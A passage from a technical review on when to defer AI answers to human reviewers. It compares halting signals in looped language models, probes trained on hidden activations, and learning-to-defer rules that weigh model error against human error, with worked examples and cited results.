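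The differences between models can be larger. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) measured the prediction depth of each token in six open models with between 7 and 21 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model without further training as an assistant, 33% of tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers, compared with 85% in GPT-OSS-20B. A threshold that suits one of these models could send nearly all or almost none of the other's answers to review.

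Part of this gap may come from the text rather than the network. Hu gave the models plain prompts without the usual chat format, and in one run of 2,048 tokens Llama-3.1-8B got stuck in a loop and used only 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, so the model's predictions probably settle early. The average depth also varied by topic across prompts about machine learning, metallic glasses and films. Hu used only nine prompts and didn't check whether the answers were right, so these results show how much depth varies but not whether the variation is related to errors.

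The lens is another source of differences. Chen et al. and Hu both use the logit lens, which on some models can make a token seem to settle in a late layer even if earlier layers had already determined it.

### Looped models

Looped models avoid the lens problem and can also vary how much computation they actually do. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times instead of stacking many different layers. Each run, or iteration, ends where the output layer normally reads, so its prediction needs no special lens. The model can stop early on an easy token and continue on a hard one.

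Extra iterations can improve a model's performance. In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) gave the same further training to versions of Llama-3.2-1B with and without added loops. The looped version scored 32.9% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 21.4% for the ordinary one.

Many looped models learn when to stop through a halting head, a small extra layer that reads the activations after each iteration. It gives the probability of stopping at that point if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is then

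p(t) = λ(t) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(t − 1))

where λ(t) is the head's output after iteration t. The last iteration takes whatever probability remains. Usually the model stops once the running total of p(t) reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

Computation can be measured as the average number of iterations that the halting head predicts or as the number that the model runs. These measures can differ widely. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, give the example of a token with a 33% chance of stopping after the first iteration, 15% after the second and 18% after the eighth and last. The average is 3.7 iterations, which suggests a fairly easy token. But the chances add up to only 82% after seven iterations, which is too low for the model to stop, so it runs all eight.

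Wu and colleagues found the same gap in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters that they trained themselves. With one common training method, the heads predicted an average of fewer than four iterations, but tokens ran for 7.6 to 7.9 of the possible eight. Because nearly every token runs close to the maximum, the count is of little use for ranking answers.

Wu and colleagues then changed the training so that it scored the prediction after every iteration and strongly favored stopping early. The model now used about three iterations per token. To test whether the extra iterations went to the right tokens, they kept the same set of iteration counts but assigned them to tokens at random. The model's error in predicting text rose from 1.2202 to 1.2285 bits per byte. This increase is small but larger than the measurement noise, and it equals about two-fifths of the model's advantage over a similar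 model without a halting head. The number of iterations therefore carries some information about which tokens benefit from more computation.

### Whether halting tracks difficulty

The link between halting and difficulty is clearest in artificial problems. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, trained small looped models to evaluate arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations without written working. The learned halting heads stopped later on expressions with more operations.

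But stopping later on hard problems didn't make the answers accurate. One model with a learned halting head reached about 75% accuracy with an average of 1.59 iterations, while another, trained without one, stopped whenever its output was confident enough and reached 100% with 1.26 iterations. Popescu and colleagues trace the problem to the halting head's effect on the rest of the model during training, since its stopping probabilities also determine how much each iteration learns.

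They also tested Ouro, a family of released looped language models with a trained halting head, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They compared the head with simple rules that stop when the output is confident or has stopped changing. In 12 comparisons with the head, the best simple rule was more accurate five times and used fewer iterations seven times. Most of the differences in accuracy were small, so the trained head seems to add little information about when to stop beyond what the model's successive outputs already provide.

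On ordinary mathematics problems, the link with difficulty nearly disappears. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) tracked eight looped models on problems from the MATH benchmark, which has five difficulty levels. The number of times the top prediction changed between iterations differed by less than 0.08 per token between the easiest and hardest levels. The only exception in the study was on a different task, arithmetic, where a model called Huginn changed its prediction 1.3 times per token on one-digit problems and 1.7 times on three-digit problems.

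In six of the eight models, 76–89% of answer tokens had their final value after the first iteration. In a test that ran the models for six iterations instead of their usual four, Ouro's halting head would not have stopped until 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after that point. Its stopping time therefore depends much more on how long the head waits after the answer has settled than on how long the answer took to settle.

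The two sets of results may not conflict. In the artificial task, the model has to do all the work inside the loops before it answers. When it writes out a solution to a MATH problem, it can spread the work over hundreds of tokens, many of which are easy to predict from the text before them. An average over all tokens could then look the same for easy and hard problems, even if a few important tokens took more iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues didn't examine those tokens separately.

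### Whether halting tracks error

The rule for training a halting signal often ignores whether the answer is correct. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, trained a small classifier to decide when Ouro-1.4B should stop working on a multiple-choice question. The classifier learned to predict whether the model's current top option would stay the same in all later iterations. If the top option is wrong but never changes, a perfect classifier would stop the model after the first iteration. A confident error would then get the least computation, and a review queue that started with the longest-running answers would put it last.

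The trained classifier added little even at predicting stability. On 8,517 test questions, Pagadala compared it with an untrained rule that stops when the option probabilities barely change between iterations. At a similar accuracy, the classifier saved only 0.1 percentage points more of the available iterations than the rule, and the margin of error included zero. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, also distinguish stability from accuracy for Huginn and Ouro by comparing each intermediate answer separately with the model's final answer and with the correct one.

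More iterations can also make a prediction worse. Olszowiec and colleagues checked how well each iteration predicted the next token of the prompt, where the right token is known. In a version of Ouro-1.4B with extra training for reasoning, later iterations corrected 7.0% of the tokens but turned 9.1% from right to wrong.

### Deferral to people

None of these studies used a computation measure to decide which answers people should check. A first test of the deep-thinking ratio would need little new data, because Chen and colleagues already have 25 scored responses to each question and know which are right. Picking one response per question and ranking these responses by the ratio would give an AUROC and the share of errors that reviewing 5% of them would catch. Repeating the calculation with self-certainty would show which score finds more errors.

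How well a halting signal identifies wrong answers could depend on when the system hands over the case. The looped model in *RecurTrace* (2026) answered 2,400 mathematics questions and had to run at least two iterations on each. Its halting head stopped the model after two iterations on 97.3% of the questions and let it continue on the other 65. Compared with stopping every question after two iterations, this changed about 56 answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. Most of the 65 answers were therefore wrong after two iterations but right once the model had finished, so a reviewer would have found many more errors by receiving them at the earlier point.

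## The case for classifiers trained on hidden activations

A computation measure relies on an assumption about what errors look like inside a network, such as that the network settles on wrong answers late. A probe doesn't need this assumption because it is trained on examples of the model's own right and wrong answers.

### How to train a probe

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, gives a typical recipe. A language model answers several thousand questions, and a program marks its answers against a key. For each answer, Wang reads the residual stream two-thirds of the way through the network, which gives a list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers per token, depending on the model. Averaging over the tokens of the answer leaves a single list, h. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b for the formula

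score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a value between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. Wang makes the two groups count equally in training even though right answers are more common, so the score is better for ranking answers than for estimating the probability that one is right.

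A classifier with thousands of weights can memorize its training examples. Wang therefore splits the questions into five parts and scores each part with a classifier trained on the other four. All the questions about one document stay in the same part, because splitting them across parts inflated the AUROC by up to 0.03.

Once trained, a probe takes almost no extra computation to run, because the model has already computed the activations. The main work is labelling examples, but some tasks need few of them. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, trained probes to judge whether Gemma 3 12B had called software tools correctly. Their best probes, trained on 25 labelled examples, led to better decisions about which calls to trust than two standard ways of recalibrating the model's output probability with 1,000 examples. The probes also received that output probability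 as an input. For summarizing scientific papers, probes were barely better than recalibration.

### Error and effort

A probe learns whatever predicts error in its training examples, which may not be the model's effort. If a model makes most of its mistakes on questions about pensions, the probe can do well by detecting that topic, even if the model's predictions settle at the same depth on every topic. Such a probe is useful to an operator whose future questions resemble the training set, but it provides little information about how the model reached any particular answer.

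In *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, Bu, Zou and colleagues estimate confidence from hidden activations without training a classifier. For each token, they compare every layer's activations with the final layer's and find the layer where the similarity curve bends most sharply. One score measures how steady the similarity was before the bend, and another measures how quickly it rose afterwards. They treat steadiness and fast convergence as signs of confidence and add the two scores with equal weight. On a set of school mathematics problems, the method reached an AUROC of 0.714 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.603 for semantic entropy. But if fast convergence went with errors on another task, these scores would rank wrong answers above correct ones, whereas a probe trained on that task would learn a negative weight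 for fast convergence.

### Learning from the path through the layers

Trajectory features are a compromise between computation measures and ordinary probes. They summarize how the representation changes from layer to layer, and a classifier learns which changes predict error. Two answers can reach similar activations by different paths, and an ordinary probe may miss the difference because it uses activations from only one point in the computation.

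Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, track the updates that each layer's MLP adds to the residual stream just before the model answers a multiple-choice question. They describe each layer with eleven numbers, including the size of its update and whether the update points with or against the running total. Another is the straight-line distance from the start to the current position, divided by the length of the path the updates trace. For two updates of equal size, this ratio is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0.71 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they point in opposite directions and cancel out.

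A logistic regression then selects the useful features by setting many of its weights to zero. It can also weight each feature by the model's output probability, so a sharp change of direction counts more when the model is confident.

Eusebi and colleagues compared this probe with the output probability alone on nine models and five tasks. The probe lowered the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The average reduction was 16.8 percentage points on questions about document summaries and 0.3 on a reading comprehension test. The probe helped most where the output probability was a poor guide. The probe also had the advantage of about 8,000 labelled answers per task, while the output probability used none.

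Summarizing how activations change across layers seems to lose a little information compared with an ordinary probe. On the tool-calling task, Subramani and colleagues scored each method on its decisions to trust or reject an answer, averaged over different penalties for error, where 1 is perfect. Similarities between each layer and the last scored 0.83, compared with 0.87 for the raw activations of a single middle or late layer and 0.78 for recalibrated output probability. In *Between the Layers Lies the Truth*, Badash, Belinkov and Freiman (2026) measured how far each layer's activations diverge from every other layer's. For a 32-layer model this gives 1,024 numbers, a quarter as many as one layer's activations. Their classifier was slightly worse than ordinary probes at ranking errors on the task it was trained for, but slightly better on other tasks.

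### Outputs as partial readouts

Activations should contain at least as much information as token probabilities, because the model computes those probabilities from its last layer's activations. Any ranking based on the probabilities can also be computed from the activations, so the best possible classifier on the activations cannot do worse than one that uses the probabilities. However, a classifier trained on limited data may fall well short of the best possible one. The argument also doesn't cover self-checks or repeated answers, which come from additional runs of the model.

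Two studies from March 2026 looked for the extra information in Gemma 3 27B. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) gave the model a trivia question and its own earlier answer, followed by a line break and a request to rate its confidence. A transformer processes each token without access to later text, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request, but they still influenced the rating. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question on which Gemma had stated low confidence, its rating fell, even though the question and answer were unchanged. Making the swap one token later had no such effect.

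Stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the activations at the line break explained a further 38%. But stated confidence was still a worse guide to errors than the answer's average log-probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that Gemma's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions explained 58% of the variation in its calibrated output probability and 39% of the variation in its stated confidence. Once the activations were known, neither output measure added much to a prediction of the other. The researchers conclude that both measures capture only part of the information in the model's internal state.

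That state also affects whether the model answers. The researchers gave Gemma the option of declining to answer, then added to its activations a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

But activations can explain how confident a model sounds without revealing much more about whether it is right, which matters more for deferral. A probe on the same activations predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the calibrated output probability. An ideal classifier would at least have matched the output probability, so the probe missed some of the available information. This may be because it was trained on about 1,000 questions, with more than 5,000 input values for each.

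Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, instead examined activations after the model had answered. They compare the difference to that between recall and recognition, since a person who cannot recall a name may still recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Using the activations at the line break, they predicted whether Gemma would go on to call its own answer wrong with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for a combination of stated confidence, token probability and whether the answer was in fact right.

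However, this probe predicts Gemma's verdict on its own answers, and Gemma judged 68% of its wrong answers correct. Even a perfect prediction of the verdict would miss those errors, and an operator could get the verdict by asking Gemma for it. Finding errors that the verdict misses requires a probe trained on whether the answers are right.

### Confident errors on financial questions

Wang tested such a probe on the cases where output confidence is weakest. Most of the questions came from FinQA, which financial analysts wrote about the filings of large American companies. A typical question requires finding two or three figures in a page of text and tables and calculating a growth rate or a share. TAT-QA, a smaller set, has shorter questions about tables in annual reports. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each reasoned step by step and ended with a number. A program marked the number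 right if it was within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for differences such as percentages written as decimals.

Wang had the models answer each question eight more times with some randomness, and counted the original answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. Qwen3-8B got 69.9% of the FinQA questions right, but 19% of all its answers were confident and wrong, which made up about 62% of its errors. The share of errors that were confident was about 44% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, which repeated its answers much less often.

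Wang compared the probe with four output scores: P(True) and three versions of token log-probability. Wang also trained a classifier on all four scores combined, using the same labels as the probe. The AUROCs among the unanimous FinQA answers were as follows.

| Model | Best single output score | Combined output scores | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
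| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beat the best single output score by 0.13 to 0.15 in all three models, and the margins of error exclude zero. Including only unanimous answers makes the task harder for output scores, because it removes the cases in which the model's repeated answers disagree and so show that it is unsure. Over all FinQA answers, the probe's lead over the combined scores was smaller, at 0.08 for Qwen, 0.05 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama. For Llama, agreement among the eight repeats beat the probe, with an AUROC of 0.820 against 0.764, but it required eight extra answers per question.

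### What the financial probe detects

Some of the probe's success has nothing to do with what the model learned in training. As a placebo, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, which cannot answer any questions. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.625. A random network turns different texts into different activations, so the probe can pick up surface features of the text that correlate with errors. Wang therefore treats about 0.63 as the baseline for a probe, instead of 0.5, which makes the result of 0.701 for Llama much less impressive. The comparison is rough, since the placebo used a smaller set of Qwen's answers and included low-confidence ones.

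The probe that reads the activations before the model writes anything still achieves most of the advantage over output scores. Reading the answer as well adds about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and almost nothing for Llama. Much of what the probe detects therefore seems to be that the model tends to get this kind of question wrong. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly found that early activations added little across questions once question difficulty was known.

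Still, the probe detects types of error that output scores mostly miss. Wang sorted the confident errors by comparing the models' reasoning with the reference calculation. In 38–53% of them, the model had found the right figures but calculated the wrong result. On these errors the probe's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output scores. The gap was also large for answers with the wrong sign, such as a fall reported as a rise. It was smaller when the model had missed a figure it needed, for example by reading the wrong year.

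### Errors caught within a review budget

On FinQA, when 20% of the answers could be reviewed, the probe caught 45% of Qwen3-8B's errors, compared with 37% for P(True) and 38% for the combined output scores. Qwen gets about 301 of every 1,000 answers wrong. Reviewing 200 of them would catch about 60 errors if the answers were chosen at random, 111 with P(True), 114 with the combined scores and 135 with the probe. The error rate among the 800 unreviewed answers would be 23.8% with P(True), 20.8% with the probe and 12.6% with a perfect ranking. The probe's lead over P(True) is about 24 errors per 1,000 answers, with an uncertainty range of about 10 to 35.

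The probe's gain over P(True) comes from confident errors. The 1,000 answers contain about 186 of these, of which the probe catches roughly 74 and P(True) 43. Subtracting these from the totals suggests that P(True) catches slightly more of the remaining errors, about 68 compared with 61. Even so, dividing the reviews between the two kinds of signal didn't reliably beat using the probe alone. Wang tested this by spending part of the budget on the answers with the worst combined output scores and the rest on those with the worst probe scores.

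For Gemma, the probe caught 44% of errors at the same budget, compared with 32% for P(True) and 38% for the combined scores. For Llama, the probe and the combined scores tied at 38%, and P(True) was close behind at 36%. The probe found more of Llama's confident errors, but Llama makes few of them. An operator can check in advance whether a model is more like Gemma or Llama in this respect by asking it each of a sample of questions several times and counting how many of the wrong answers are unanimous.

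### Limits of the financial results

The results on TAT-QA are weaker. Among unanimous answers, the probe beat the best output score by 0.06 to 0.12, but each model had only 44 to 74 confident errors, and the margin of error includes zero for two of the three models. When the models were unsure, the combined output scores did better than the probe for all three models. Over all TAT-QA answers, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

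The probe also did poorly when it was trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse. Its AUROC fell by roughly 0.07 to 0.16, usually to below that of the output scores on the new set. The questions in both sets call for numbers from company reports, so the change of task is modest. A probe would probably fail this way if it had mainly learned which kinds of FinQA question a model gets wrong, though Wang doesn't identify the cause. The operator therefore needs new labelled answers for each task.

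Wang also didn't compare the probe with a detector based on the model's written reasoning. Such a detector can be simple. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the strongest tested method that didn't use activations was a classifier using eleven text features, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

The three models have only 8 to 9 billion parameters, and Wang turned off Qwen3-8B's built-in reasoning mode to make it comparable with the others. Althoubi found that turning this mode on makes the model's wrong answers more alike. Confident errors could then make up a larger share of its mistakes. That would make a working probe more valuable, but Wang's results don't show whether the probe would still detect these errors.

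## The case for modelling the human as well as the AI

Output confidence, computation measures and probes all estimate how likely the model is to be wrong. Deferring a case to a person helps only if the person does better, so learning to defer also estimates how likely the person is to be wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the approach and gave the example of a model that detects skin cancer. The model is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so a system that relies on its confidence would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even less accurate on them, it may be better to use the model's uncertain diagnosis.

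### An example with 200 cases

Suppose an operator has 100 cases of kind A, 100 cases of kind B, and enough staff time to review 100. On kind A, the model is right 60% of the time and the human 55%. On kind B, the model is right 80% of the time and the human 97%. The operator would get 157 right answers by sending kind B to people, but only 135 by sending kind A.

| Cases sent to people | Right on kind A | Right on kind B | Total right |
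|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Kind A, where the model is less certain | 55 | 80 | 135 |
| 100 chosen at random | 57.5 | 88.5 | 146 |
| Kind B | 60 | 97 | 157 |

Deferring the less certain cases gives fewer right answers than deferring cases at random, and fewer even than having no reviewers. This would happen even if the model's confidence were perfectly calibrated. Using error recall to choose which cases to defer would also lead the operator to pick kind A, the wrong choice, because it contains 40 of the model's 60 errors and kind B only 20. Hiring enough staff to review all 200 cases would give 152 right answers, five fewer than reviewing kind B alone.

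### The optimal rule

As in Chow's rule, a wrong answer costs 1 and a review costs c, but now the human can be wrong too. For any one case, let a be the probability that the model is wrong and h the probability that the human is wrong. Let r be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. The expected loss of the joint system is then the average over all cases of

(1 − r) × a + r × (h + c)

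A case costs a if the model decides it and h + c if the human does. The choice for one case doesn't affect the others, so the loss is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option every time:

defer when a − h > c

In the example, a − h is −0.05 for kind A and 0.17 for kind B. The system should therefore never defer kind A, and should defer kind B whenever the cost of a review, c, is less than 0.17. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves this rule for the case where reviews have no cost, and *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* extends it to reviews with a cost. The second paper also shows that limiting the share of deferred cases is equivalent to setting some value of c. An operator with a fixed review budget can therefore rank the cases by a − h and defer those with the highest values first.

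If the human is equally reliable everywhere, h is a constant and this is Chow's rule with the threshold shifted by h.

Confidence can also be enough under a weaker condition. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves that ranking cases by the model's chance of error is optimal if it gives the same order as ranking them by a − h. Confidence can therefore be enough even when people do worse on difficult cases, provided that the model's accuracy falls faster than theirs. For example, if the human always makes half as many errors as the model, a − h is half of a, and both rankings are the same.

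The condition fails when the human is a specialist who does well on some kinds of case and badly on others. It also fails when nobody can do well, for example because the recorded "correct" answers are partly random. The model's confidence is rightly low in this second situation, but having a human review those cases wastes time.

The human may also have information that the model lacks. In the melanoma example, the doctor can order further tests. The model might therefore perform very poorly on a case that the doctor would find easy, and an operator could learn this only from records of the doctor's past decisions.

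### How to train a deferral rule

To learn a rule that makes few errors, researchers train a neural network on a smooth substitute for the number of errors, called a surrogate loss. Neural networks learn through many tiny changes to their weights, each of which should reduce the loss a little. A tiny change usually leaves the number of errors on past cases the same, so counting errors doesn't show which way to change the weights.

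The surrogate that Mozannar and Sontag propose treats deferral as an extra answer. If a task has ten possible labels, the network produces eleven scores and converts them into probabilities q that add up to 1. The loss on one training example is

−log q(correct label) − z × log q(defer)

where z is 1 if the human got the example right and 0 if not. When the human was wrong, this is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the human was right, the network also reduces its loss by giving more probability to deferral.

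With enough training data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each label's q is its true probability divided by 2 − h, and q(defer) is the human's chance of being right, 1 − h, divided by the same number. The system defers when q(defer) is the highest q, which happens when the human is more likely to be right than the model. For kind A, q is 0.39 for the best label and 0.35 for deferral, so the model decides. For kind B, the values are 0.41 and 0.49, so the system defers to the human.

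A surrogate is consistent if minimizing it leads to the same decisions as minimizing the real loss. This guarantee applies to a network that can represent any function, which no real network can. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) therefore also consider a guarantee for limited networks. It requires that if some network of the chosen type would make the joint system perfect, minimizing the surrogate must also produce a perfect system. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate doesn't have this property, but Mao and colleagues construct surrogates that do, including for systems with several experts.

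Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the model focus on cases where the human is weak. Mozannar and Sontag simulated data with two groups and a human who was as accurate as possible on one of them. They used a linear model. Joint training did best when it gave no weight to classifying the examples the human got right. Over 200 trials, it was 6.4 percentage points more accurate on average than a method that estimated the model's and the human's errors separately.

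Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so an operator would fit the deferral rule without changing the model. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* describes a simple way to do this, in which each past case gets a target of 1 if only the second decision-maker was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average target equals a − h, so a small predictor trained on these targets estimates the quantity that the optimal rule uses. The second decision-maker in that paper is a larger AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a human.

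If the review budget changes, the operator only has to change the threshold on the prediction. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, fit a different type of score to a fixed model and found that it also kept its performance at different deferral rates without retraining.

### Data on human decisions

Each training example needs an input, the correct answer and the human's answer. Many datasets have the first two, but few have the human's answer. The records of a working deferral system contain human decisions, but only for the cases that the system deferred.

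Mozannar and Sontag tested whether a small number of human answers is enough to train a deferral system. They used 55,000 photographs in ten categories, of which 5,000 had answers from a simulated typical annotator based on real people's labels. They trained a predictor of human error on the 5,000 and used it to estimate whether the annotator would be wrong on the rest. The resulting system was right on 96.3% of new images, compared with 95.1% for a system that estimated model and human error separately and 95.2% for the annotator alone. However, it deferred 48% of the images, while the system with separate estimates deferred only 21%, so part of the improvement may come from the extra human work.

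Madras and colleagues suggest collecting decisions from many people, since different people's decisions tend to follow common patterns. This makes the data easier to gather, but the estimate then describes an average reviewer. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method by Nguyen and colleagues that can learn even when some human answers are missing. The paper also proposes choosing among experts without training a deferral rule. It does this with conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to give each case a set of plausible answers.

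Accurate estimates of human error don't guarantee a fair system. In an experiment on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged if they were in African-American English. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated human. When a system used separate estimates of their errors to divide the tweets between them, the gap rose to 0.449.

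### Several experts and limited time

When several experts are available, the operator compares the model's chance of error with each expert's chance of error plus the cost of asking that expert. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong on a case. A junior reviewer would be wrong 15% of the time and costs 0.05, while a senior reviewer would be wrong 5% of the time and costs 0.20. The totals are 0.30 for the model, 0.20 for the junior reviewer and 0.25 for the senior reviewer, so the case should go to the junior reviewer, even though the senior one is more accurate.

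These comparisons require a separate error estimate for every expert. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) points out that a system that learns while it operates generally has no loss data for experts it did not ask. For example, an operator who always asks the junior reviewer will never find out how the senior one would have done.

Expert time is also limited, so each deferred case can delay the next. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues work out the best rule for deferring when questions wait in a queue. Deferring a question requires a review and makes other questions wait longer, so the model's answer must be more doubtful to justify a review when the queue is long.

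In the paper's experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a review in any round. Under the paper's formula, if the queue is empty, the last question of the session should go to an expert when the AI's chance of getting it wrong is above about 31%. If four questions are already waiting, the threshold is about 65%.

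Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right, so their rule accounts for the human's time but not the human's errors. They describe a 2024 study by Alves and colleagues that accounted for both. It assigned cases to several experts using estimates of each expert's errors and a limit on each expert's workload.

### Where internal signals fit

The optimal rule doesn't specify how to estimate the two error probabilities. The estimate for the model can use output confidence, a computation measure, a probe, or any combination of them. An internal signal is useful if it makes that estimate more accurate.

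Suppose a probe divides each kind of case in the 200-case example into two halves. The model is right on 40% of one half of kind A and 80% of the other, and on 65% of one half of kind B and 95% of the other. If the human is equally accurate on both halves of each kind, the best use of 100 reviews is to defer the half of each kind where the model is less accurate. This gives 163.5 right answers on average, compared with 157 for deferring all of kind B.

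Ranking the cases by the probe's estimate of the model's error would select the same 100 cases, so with this probe the operator wouldn't need any information about the human. But if there were time for only 50 reviews, that ranking would select the weaker half of kind A and gain 7.5 right answers, while ranking by a − h would select the weaker half of kind B and gain 16.

The probe's benefit also depends on how hard the selected cases are for people. If the human were right on only 40% of the weaker half of kind A, having them review those cases would gain nothing.

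A model's activations might also help to estimate the human's error. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025), Lugoloobi and Russell trained probes on 60 models to predict a problem's difficulty from the model's activations after reading it. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation with difficulty scores based on human results of 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for competitive programming. For a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores were based on other language models' results, the correlation was only 0.58.

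Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent how hard a problem is for humans better than how hard it is for AI. But the problems differed between the two cases, which could explain part of the gap. The staff who review a company's AI decisions may also struggle with different problems than people who enter mathematics competitions do.

Measures of a model's internal computation also carry some information about human performance. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, compared 20 models with people on tasks such as naming the capital of Illinois, where Chicago competes with the right answer, Springfield. Measures of how the model's prediction developed across its layers often improved estimates of human accuracy and response time, even after the researchers accounted for the final layer's output. However, most of these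 measures track the probability or rank of the correct answer, which an operator deciding whether to defer doesn't know. Measures of how widely the model spreads its probability can be calculated without knowing the answer.

### Scarce and changing data on people

People who prefer confidence alone can accept the optimal rule and still doubt that anyone can estimate h well enough to apply it. Small differences in human accuracy take a lot of data to detect. If people are right on 90% of one kind of case and 85% of another, an operator would need about 330 human decisions on each kind for a difference of that size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With fewer decisions, the operator may be responding to noise.

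Large differences take much less data to detect. In the 200-case example, the human's true accuracy on kind A is 55%, and the operator would wrongly prefer to defer those cases only after estimating it at more than 77%. With 50 past decisions on kind A, the standard error of the estimate is about 7 percentage points, so an overestimate of more than 22 points is unlikely. A rough estimate for each broad kind of case may therefore be enough to avoid the worst choices.

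Human accuracy also changes over time, which is a harder problem. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. For healthy cases, an estimate of h from early-morning decisions would be 11 percentage points too high by late morning.

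Mou and colleagues respond by letting h depend on time. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real image annotators over a session, and compared a fixed deferral rule with one that also received the expert's recent results. Adding the recent results raised the joint system's accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the annotator with the sharpest decline, and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the annotator with the smallest gain. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest gain in the replay could not be distinguished from chance.

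Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of decline, and withholding the recent results reduced accuracy by at most 0.36 points. An operator might therefore do fairly well with a typical fatigue curve, as long as reviewers' performance keeps following it.

Confidence alone can still be enough to rank cases for deferral when a reviewer's accuracy changes over time. If fatigue lowers the reviewer's accuracy by the same amount on every case, the operator may want to defer fewer cases in the afternoon, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking changes only if fatigue affects some kinds of case more than others, and Mou and colleagues note that it may affect difficult cases more.

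A fixed confidence threshold needs human-checked answers too. In one of Saketos and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B answered each medical exam question 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. Across two models, a system that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best system that learned from expert reviews.

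When a system learns from expert reviews, the first few answers checked at some confidence level may happen to be right. The system may then stop deferring answers at that level, so it never gets the reviews that would show many of them are wrong. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews have come in. The same problem affects estimates of the human's accuracy, since a system that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no evidence of when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check.

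## Does more computation mean an answer is more or less likely to be right?

The evidence is mixed on whether more computation means an answer is more likely to be right, so an operator using a computation measure for deferral has to know which end of the ranking to send to reviewers. In Baldock and colleagues' image networks, classifications that settled in late layers were wrong more often, which suggests reviewing those. But Chen and colleagues found that language model responses with a higher deep-thinking ratio were right more often, which suggests reviewing the responses with the lowest ratios. Choosing the wrong end turns an AUROC of 0.70 into 0.30, so reviewers find fewer errors than they would by picking cases at random.

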